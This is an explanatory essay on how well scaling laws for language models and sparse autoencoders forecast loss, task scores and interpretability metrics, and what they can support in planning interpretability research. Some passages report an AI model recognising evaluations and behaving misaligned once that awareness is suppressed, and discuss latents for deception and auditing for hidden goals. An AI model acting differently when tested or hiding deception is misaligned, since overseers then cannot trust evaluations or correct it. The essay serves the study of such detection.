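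Marin's *About Delphi* reports a forecast that held up on a larger model. Delphi is a set of open language models with training budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training compute). The Marin team registered a forecast in advance of the final loss for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss.

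Small errors in loss can correspond to large amounts of compute. In that survey, nearly all the studies that fitted a power law without a floor found that loss falls roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is compute. At that rate, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes about 22 percent more compute. An error of 0.2 percent in loss therefore corresponds to about 4 percent of the compute, and an error of 5 percent to a factor of 2.7.

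A close fit to the smaller runs would not have guaranteed Delphi's result. For each of four published sets of training runs, *Ambiguous Fits* looked for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest training budget, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

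Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared two formulas on held-out runs. The usual one adds a term for model size N to a term for training tokens D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k, so that the benefit of a larger model depends on how much data it has:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

They tested both on an existing collection of runs called Farseer and on their own grid at Meta. The table gives the average error in percent.

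| Runs and formula | Inside the fitted range | Larger models | More data | Far beyond both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, usual formula | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Farseer, with k | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Meta, usual formula | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Meta, with k | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

On Meta's runs, both formulas explained more than 99 percent of the variance inside the fitted range, but far outside it the formula without the extra constant had seven times the error of the one with it. That advantage almost disappeared on the Farseer runs farthest outside the range, so adding the constant does not reliably reduce the error. The tests far outside the range are also small, with seven runs from Farseer and three from Meta.

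### Dividing compute between size and data

Scaling laws have a worse record when people use them to decide how large a model to train. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed, based on their measurements, that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Since compute is roughly proportional to model size times training tokens, the number of tokens should grow only as C^0.27. With 100 times more compute, a developer would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as many tokens.

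In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the number of training tokens should grow at about the same rate, roughly as the square root of compute (C^0.5). With 100 times more compute, the model should then be 10 times larger and train on 10 times as many tokens. Anyone who had followed the earlier rule for that increase would have built a model almost three times too large and trained it on about a third of the data it needed.

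Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their equations would eventually contradict each other. Their rule for allocating compute increases training data so slowly that, at some point, the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss their data equation allows for that many tokens. They expected their predictions to fail before that point, but its location depended heavily on the exact exponents.

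This correction also contained errors. Hoffmann's team had estimated its law in three ways, and in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the third from data they reconstructed from the published plots. They found that the reported constants fitted those data poorly and disagreed with the results of the other two methods. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed constants biased the predictions further. Confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

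*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked this by recovering the data from the figure's graphics code. The interval for the exponent was about 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the reported width of about 0.001. The rule still held, because the central estimate stayed at about 0.50.

That paper also found a likely cause of the narrow interval. Researchers often measure uncertainty by resampling their runs many times, refitting the law to each sample and checking how much the fitted values vary. If every refit starts from the original fit instead of from scratch, the values can stay artificially close together. Using this shortcut reproduced the narrow interval.

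The allocation rule did badly even though loss forecasts from the same kind of data did well, because loss changes very little with model size near the best size. A small error in the loss curve can therefore move the optimum a long way. Videau and colleagues found that, at the largest training budgets, the best ratios of tokens to parameters from their two formulas differ 100-fold. Working backwards from a target error to a dictionary size has the same problem, as with the two curves for GPT-4, which gave sizes about 40 times apart.

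### Scores on tasks

People usually care about what a language model can do, and its loss is only a proxy for that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how task scores relate to prediction loss. In 18 tasks (39 percent), the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. In the other 28, scores either got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

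The 39 percent is a count of curve shapes in one study, not a success rate for forecasts. Some of the irregular tasks might look regular over a wider range of models. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, for example, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. Another group's models covered a wider range and did show a trend.

Small changes to the setup could also change the trend. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than those trained on another. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead of web text. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another. The two studies differed in model design, the format of the questions and the number of answer choices.

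*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that task forecasts fail because averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information and because no single family of curves suits every task. Both problems could apply to sparse autoencoders. Reconstruction error is also an average over tokens, and as dictionaries grow, the measures more closely tied to understanding don't all move in the same direction.

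### Error bars beyond the data

A forecast with an accurate error bar can be useful even when its central estimate is off. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested the usual error bars on simulated training runs. At scales beyond the fitted range, intervals that should have contained the true losses 95 percent of the time did so only 61 percent of the time.

This figure is for joint coverage, which normally requires every held-out point to fall inside its interval. If five independent intervals each had a 95 percent chance of containing their point, all five would do so only 77 percent of the time. Some of the shortfall could therefore come from the scoring rule.

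The proposed remedy, a conformal interval, bases its width on a fitted law's errors on runs set aside to measure them. For instance, if 90 percent of those errors are below 3 percent, the next forecast gets an interval of about 3 percent either way. In the simulation, intervals meant to cover 90 percent of cases covered 89.7 percent. But the method's usual guarantee assumes that past errors are typical of future ones, and errors on small runs may not be typical of errors on a much larger one.

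### Sparse autoencoders

No published scaling law for sparse autoencoders appears to have passed a test on a dictionary much larger than those used to fit it. The closest attempt is a forecast by Koriagin and colleagues, which covered one doubling in size. They also applied their curve to other layers of Llama and to three Qwen3 models. It fitted closely, with a typical error below 0.001 in explained variance, but they had refitted its level to each new set of measurements. All the dictionaries in this second test had 32,000 latents, so it shows that the effect of repeated training data carries over, but not whether the effect of dictionary size does.

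The two largest dictionaries from 2024 don't provide a stronger test, because Gao and colleagues didn't train their 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence and Anthropic didn't publish the exponents needed to check its 34-million-latent one.

### A language model with a concept layer

The longest-range forecast for interpretability concerns Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs designed to be interpretable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of only predicting the next one.

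Just before the output, a concept layer splits the model's activation vector into three parts. The first is a combination of 33,732 known concepts, which have names and descriptions. The second is a combination of about 101,000 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The third is a residual containing whatever the other two miss. The output scores are a linear function of the vector, so each score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. Guide Labs built an automated system to label its training text with the known concepts.

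The company used four metrics:

- **Concept loss** measures how badly the layer predicts which known concepts appear in a passage.
- **Independence loss** measures how much the known and unknown parts carry the same information.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of an output score that comes from the two concept parts. If the known part contributes 5, the unknown part 3 and the residual 2, it is 0.8.
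- **Concept alignment** is a rating from 1 to 5, given by another language model, for how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name.

Lower is better for the first two, and higher is better for the others.

### The Steerling-8B forecasts

Guide Labs trained smaller versions of Steerling-8B at four compute budgets, from 10^19 to 3.09 × 10^20 FLOP, a 31-fold range. Training the full model took 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 246 times the largest of these budgets. A formula with a floor and separate terms for model size and data forecast a prediction loss of 2.61 nats, and the measured loss was 2.72. The gap of 0.11 means the model on average gave the correct tokens probabilities about 10 percent lower than forecast.

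A straight line on logarithmic axes predicted 2.25, so including a floor greatly improved the forecast. But an error of 4 percent is about 20 times Delphi's error over a similar distance. The small runs also provided almost no constraint on the floor, with a 90 percent interval from 0.14 to 2.47 nats.

Guide Labs fitted the four metrics with one curve that depends only on compute and another that depends on model size and training tokens. The first column below is calculated from the compute curve's published constants.

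| Metric | Compute curve at the largest small budget | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | about 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 7.1 | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.82 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | 3.58 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Madsen and colleagues report that three of the four metrics were close to the compute forecast, differing by at most 0.0004 for concept loss, 0.04 for contribution and 0.10 for alignment. These differences are small relative to the full range of each scale, but it is better to compare them with how much each metric was expected to change.

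The contribution forecast missed by 0.04, only slightly better than assuming no improvement beyond the largest of the small budgets, which would have missed by about 0.05. The share of the output that bypassed the concepts (the residual) was 12.4 percent, almost half again as large as the predicted 8.5 percent. The alignment forecast was more useful, since it missed by 0.10, while assuming no change would have missed by 0.19. For concept loss, even an error of 0.0004 would be a fifth of the measured value.

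The curve based on model size and tokens explained 88 to 94 percent of the variance in the small diffusion models' metrics, compared with 50 to 75 percent for the curve based on compute alone. But its forecasts were worse for alignment and independence loss and only slightly better for contribution. It also predicted a maximum contribution of 0.864, which Steerling-8B exceeded.

### The fourth metric

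Independence loss was 1.55, better than the 2.16 forecast from compute, and the paper describes this as a favourable surprise. But it was also 2.5 times the 0.62 predicted by the other formula, which means the known and unknown concepts overlapped far more than that formula predicted.

The result also depends on when in training one measures it. Independence loss stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply in the final third, peaking at around 2.7 and ending the run at 1.91. Guide Labs traced the rise to a training schedule that hid too many tokens and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions instead of the supplied labels. The problem had not been visible in the company's small experiments.

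Guide Labs then trained the model for another 150 billion tokens with a different recipe, including a new penalty aimed at this overlap. This lowered the metric to 1.55, the value the company compared with the forecast. After further training to follow instructions, the metric rose to 2.86, which is worse than either forecast. The small models hadn't exactly followed either the original schedule or the revised recipe. They had also trained only on web text, whereas Steerling-8B's training included synthetic text, mathematics and code. A forecast from the small models therefore couldn't account for changes that Guide Labs made after seeing the large run go wrong.

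The four metrics also did little to predict a practical failure. A model with explicit concepts should be steerable, meaning that strengthening a concept inside it should make its text express that concept. Late in the main run, roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Steering produced more of the target concept than asking for it in a prompt, but the text was much worse. On a combined score out of 2, steering got 1.02 and prompting got 1.16. The model had not been trained with such interventions, and later training that included them raised the steering score to 1.15.

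### Built-in concepts and ordinary models

Even an accurate forecast for Steerling-8B would be weak evidence of how well people can read an ordinary model. Guide Labs chose the known concepts in advance and trained the model to use them. With an ordinary model, researchers have to discover what it represents, and nothing in training encourages it to organize its activations in a way they can interpret. Three of the metrics also measure things that Guide Labs' training directly encouraged. Concept alignment was the exception in the small models, because nothing in their training directly linked a concept to the tokens that express it. Steerling-8B's later training did reward it for favouring such tokens when researchers strengthened a concept, although its alignment score rose only from 3.73 to 3.77.

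A high concept contribution also doesn't mean that people understand the output, because the score includes the unknown concepts. A model could score close to 1 while relying mostly on concepts that nobody has named.

Some of the improvement with scale may come from the concept layer's fixed size. The layer makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest design, which has a 10-million-parameter backbone, but about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The researchers acknowledge that this puts the smallest models at a disadvantage and probably makes the prediction-loss curves too steep. The fixed size could affect the interpretability metrics in the same way.

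Guide Labs developed the model, designed the concept layer and ran the test. Its paper describes refitting the curves without the large model. This is a fair held-out test, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance. The test also covers only one large model, so it can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

### Other trends with model size

Studies of ordinary models have looked at whether larger ones are easier to read, without testing a forecast on a still larger model. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to read a problem's difficulty from the activations of 60 models. They scored each probe by its rank correlation ρ with the difficulty ratings, where 1 is perfect, and fitted a power law to the remaining gap:

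1 − ρ = C N^(−α)

| Problems | Exponent α | Fall in the gap for a model 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | 0.066 | 14% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.045 | 10% |
| School mathematics, rated by language-model results | 0.020 | 5% |

These improvements are slow. With an exponent of 0.045, halving the gap would take a model about 5 million times larger. The fits are also loose. On a logarithmic scale, model size explained 40 percent of the variation for competition mathematics and 12 percent for school mathematics. The paper describes competition mathematics scores rising from 0.82 to 0.89 with model size, but the fitted exponent would raise a score of 0.82 only to about 0.85 over a hundredfold increase in size.

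For each model, Lugoloobi and Russell used the best probe from any layer and token position. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score by chance alone. This could explain part of such a weak trend, so extending these curves to a much larger model would be risky.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) found that explanations did not consistently improve with model size, so there was no consistent trend to extrapolate. They compared 11 image classifiers with 7 to 303 million parameters on three sets of images, using five methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. They checked whether the highlighted pixels fell inside the relevant region, such as an infected area that clinicians had marked on a chest X-ray. Smaller models often did as well as larger ones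 or better. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, the models classified images fairly well, but the highlighted pixels almost never matched the marked areas.

The marked areas covered only 1.4 percent of those X-rays on average, so a small error in location could sharply lower the score. The methods explain individual decisions rather than list a model's features, so the result is only indirect evidence about sparse autoencoders. But it does count against assuming that explanations improve whenever models get larger.

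## Which planning decisions can these scaling laws support?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published plans for their interpretability research, and those plans depend very little on scaling laws.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that the features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were orders of magnitude short of the full set. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself. Their scaling rule links the rarity of a concept to the number of working latents needed to find it, but it doesn't give the number of features at each level of rarity, so "orders of magnitude" was an informed guess.

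In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also bet strongly that interpretability, on its current trajectory, will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. He cites no fitted curve for that trajectory, and his optimism comes from recent research. Anthropic had traced some of the steps by which a model reaches an answer. In one exercise, several teams had also found a flaw that another team had planted in a model, some with the help of interpretability tools.

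Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they write that they think they would have progressed faster if they had not judged their work by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. They couldn't say how low the error needed to be, or what a somewhat lower error would allow anyone to do. They learned far more from tasks with a clear result. For example, they had predicted that probes built from a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The team now starts from a task that stands in for a safety goal, and it doesn't accept lower reconstruction error as such a task.

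Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but over the past year has shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons come from current models and don't depend on the exponent of an error curve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may catch less. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

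### The cost of halving the error

A planner who wanted to use the curves would probably start with a budget. Under OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 at k = 32, halving the reducible error of a dictionary with 16.8 million latents takes about 71 times as many latents. That lowers the total error only from 0.30 to 0.25. If the tokens needed for convergence grow as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, the larger dictionary also needs 16 times as many tokens, so compute rises about 1,100-fold.

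Training a hypothetical subject model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations, by the usual count of six operations per parameter per token. If the model's activation vectors have 10,000 entries, the same count gives 8 × 10^22 operations for training a dictionary with 16.8 million latents on 40 billion tokens, or about 1.3 percent as much. (OpenAI's run of that size stopped short of convergence.) An 1,100-fold increase would bring the dictionary's compute to about 15 times the subject model's, for one layer alone. Software that skips inactive latents could reduce this several-fold, but Anthropic's remark about the compute needed for a full set looks reasonable.

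The calculation assumes that the formula still holds for a dictionary roughly 10,000 times larger than those in OpenAI's plot, that no more latents die as the dictionary grows, and that the token trend continues. If tokens have to grow in proportion to latents, compute rises by a factor of about 5,000.

A different floor would change both the reduction in error and the compute needed to achieve it. With a floor of 0.09, the value from OpenAI's compute fit, and the same exponent and starting error, the same amount of compute would lower the error to just under 0.20. In practice, changing the floor also changes the fitted exponent, so it is better to compare whole curves. For the three curves that nearly coincide between 2,048 and 131,072 latents, the table shows the compute needed to reach an error of 0.25, relative to a converged run with 16.8 million latents.

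| Curve | Latents needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Published curve, floor 0.199 | 1.1 billion | about 900 times |
| Two power laws, no floor | 220 million | about 70 times |
| Plain power law, no floor | 25 million | about 2 times |

The largest budget is nearly 500 times the smallest.

A planner could also get reconstruction error below 0.25 with much less compute by leaving the dictionary at 16.8 million latents and raising k from 32 to 128. The published formula then gives an error of 0.23. However, each token would have four times as many active latents to interpret, and each latent tends to be harder to explain. A planner whose only target was reconstruction error would still choose this option.

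### Four decisions

| Decision | What has to hold | Support from scaling laws |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for a slightly larger run | The trend continues a little further | Good |
| Compute for a given error on a known model | The curve has the right shape all the way to the target | Fair up to about ten times the measured size, poor beyond |
| Share of features covered on a future model | The curve carries over, and error tracks the number of features | Poor |
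| A safety argument that a dangerous feature would be found | The feature has its own latent, which people understand and which activates when it should | Almost none |

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly used their curves for the first of these, for instance to choose learning rates. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training still converged fell as 1/√n, so a dictionary four times larger needs a rate about half as high. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget. Mistakes here do little harm because they show up in the loss within the same run. Even so, Templeton and colleagues warned that the best split of compute between latents and training steps might change at larger budgets.

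Planners can reasonably forecast the error of a larger dictionary on a known model over a short extrapolation, where the three curves for GPT-4 still nearly agree. They still have to decide what error to aim for. OpenAI's results help a little with this. At fixed sparsity, reconstruction error had a clean power-law relation to the extra prediction loss from using rebuilt activations, so a forecast of one can serve as a forecast of the other. This works only if k stays the same after training, because changing it broke the relation.

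That loss may still be large by the standards of language models. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Tracing a computation through several layers would need several autoencoders at once, and their losses could add up, but a curve for one layer doesn't include this effect. Neel Nanda replied that he agreed in general, but that converting the loss to compute is difficult because the right scaling curve for a given language model is usually hard to find.

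Bushnaq also pointed out that an autoencoder could capture only half or a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. This is the main obstacle to the third decision. Suppose a model has a billion features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and a dictionary has latents for the 12 million most common. It covers 1.2 percent of the features but about 79 percent of their occurrences. If the model has 10 billion features instead, the dictionary covers only 0.12 percent of them but still 71 percent of their occurrences. Reconstruction error depends on occurrences, so it is nearly useless for counting rare features.

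The number of features is uncertain even for Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in it and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The first number includes dead latents (only about 12 million were working), and the second is a guess. For a future model, the planner would also need the scaling exponent, which OpenAI found was worse in larger models, though it didn't publish by how much. Some of the extra latents might also tile manifolds and add no new features.

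### Finding a dangerous feature

Scaling laws bear mainly on one step of a safety argument, which is whether the dictionary has a latent for the dangerous property. The argument also requires that the model represents that property as a feature, that the dictionary's training text contains enough examples of it, that someone labels the latent correctly, and that the latent activates in the case that matters.

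Even that step fails for a rare enough feature. Suppose a feature for deceiving the model's developers appears once in 10 billion tokens. By Anthropic's rule, a dictionary would need about 10 billion working latents to include it, and a training run of 40 billion tokens would contain about four examples. If the dictionary missed the feature and failed completely on those tokens, the average reconstruction error would rise by about one ten-billionth. That increase would be too small to see on a curve, because training weights features by how often and how strongly they appear, regardless of how dangerous they are.

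It also isn't clear which text the frequency refers to. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the frequency that mattered was a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in the subject model's, because the two datasets were very similar. If a behaviour appears only when a model works as an agent, the web pages used to train a dictionary may include discussions of it but no examples. Researchers could collect text in which the feature is a thousand times more common, and by the same rule they would need about a thousandth as many latents. But they would have to know what they were looking for, and in that case an ordinary probe may be enough.

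Finding a latent for a concept isn't enough for a safety argument either. When a latent was strongly active, Anthropic could usually confirm that its concept was present. It had more difficulty measuring how reliably a latent activates when its concept is present, which a safety argument depends on. With absorption, a latent can seem to track its concept on typical examples but fail to activate on others. Anthropic also found latents for deception and power-seeking in Sonnet, but cautioned that a model can know about lies without being disposed to tell them.

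Nanda is pessimistic about this kind of assurance. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. According to a course outline from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, he thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one of several layers of defence.

Audits with planted problems provide more direct evidence than an error curve. If researchers plant 30 different problems in copies of a model and auditors find all 30, the miss rate for problems of that kind is below about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 problems with no misses. Natural problems may be harder to find than planted ones, so even a perfect score would only partly support the safety argument.

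### A forecasting procedure

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a dictionary ten times larger than its current largest one would help auditors find hidden goals in a model. It can begin by fitting the scaling curve to its smaller runs and checking how well the curve predicts the largest ones. Ideally, the largest runs would be about ten times larger than the others, because a formula that works over one doubling may fail over three.

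The laboratory can put the held-out runs back into the fit once the test is over, so their compute isn't wasted. This matters because the largest runs use the most compute. In a series where each dictionary is twice the size (n) of the last and tokens grow as n^0.65, the final run takes about two-thirds of the total. Holding runs out only prevents the laboratory from choosing a formula after seeing their results.

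Planners should fit several types of curve, including power laws with and without a floor, a sum of two power laws, and a logarithmic curve. They can drop any curve whose error on the held-out runs is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The forecast is then the full range of predictions from the remaining curves. Averaging those curves, or putting a conformal interval around only one, would hide how much they disagree.

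The next step is to measure the audit's success rate at each dictionary size and forecast that rate directly. The comparison should include simpler methods, because a larger dictionary may do better than a smaller one and still be a worse choice than one of them. Nanda and colleagues give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to show no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that awareness by subtracting a direction from the activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than ordinary steering, and nobody could have learned that from reconstruction error. If the success rates are too noisy to show a trend with size, the forecast should be that size has no detectable effect.

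A task can also become a bad proxy. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only models that state outright that they should lie. It would do well on a carelessly designed benchmark but miss strategic deception. A related problem, which Amodei raises in a footnote, is that an interpretability test loses some of its independence each time developers use it to adjust training. The laboratory can limit both problems by keeping some audit cases hidden until it is time to check the forecast.

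It should write the forecast down before training the larger dictionary. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows a workable format for a different subject. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building a method for finding ways past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic gave a target date of January 1, 2027, said how it would judge success and stated "moderate confidence". It recorded the goal as complete on October 6. An interpretability forecast could use the same format but replace "moderate confidence" with a probability, so that people can later score a series of forecasts.

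The laboratory should decide at the same time which results would change the plan. For GPT-4 at k = 32, an error near 0.26 from a converged run with 16.8 million latents would support the plain power law, and an error of 0.25 would then be easy to reach. An error of 0.29 or 0.30 would mean that reaching 0.25 takes between 70 and 900 times the compute. The run probably couldn't show whether the higher error comes from a floor or a slow second power law, but the difference doesn't matter to a laboratory that can't get 70 times the compute. For the audit, the laboratory might stop enlarging the dictionary unless the larger one finds at least 10 percentage points more of the planted goals than both the smaller one and the best simple method.

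### When a rough forecast is enough

A laboratory has to divide up its budget whether or not it trusts a scaling law, and a plan made without a forecast usually assumes one implicitly, such as that next year's tools will be about as good as this year's. A rough forecast is good enough when all the plausible curves lead to the same choice. For a converged dictionary with 16.8 million latents, doubling the compute lowers the error by 2 to 4 percent under all three GPT-4 curves. Someone choosing between doubling the compute and hiring another auditor therefore doesn't need to know which curve is right.

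Amodei's guess of a billion concepts can serve the same purpose. With Anthropic's 2024 recipe, a dictionary with a billion working latents would need to be about 85 times the size of the largest one. This assumes the share of dead latents stays at 65 percent, although that share had been rising with dictionary size. The compute would be about 1,500 times greater if tokens grow as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, and about 7,300 times greater if they grow in proportion to n. Although this range is wide and rests on a guess, it would have been enough for a planner in 2025 to conclude that larger dictionaries alone were unlikely to reach the 2027 goal.

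Such a forecast applies only to existing methods, and a better method can shift the whole curve. If Anthropic had matched OpenAI's 7 percent share of dead latents, its 34-million-latent dictionary would have had about 31 million working latents instead of 12 million. That gain would otherwise have taken about five times the compute. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected more broadly that planning around foreseeable payoffs steers people away from the most important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have forecast what their work would lead to. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should do open-ended research, but they think curiosity already attracts more people to it than its value justifies.

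The choice of curve can also depend on the consequences of being wrong. A laboratory can reasonably give the optimistic curves some weight when deciding whether to fund another dictionary, because at worst it loses the money. It should assume the pessimistic curve when deciding whether to deploy a model based on what the dictionary finds. If that curve is wrong, the laboratory will have paid for safeguards it didn't need.
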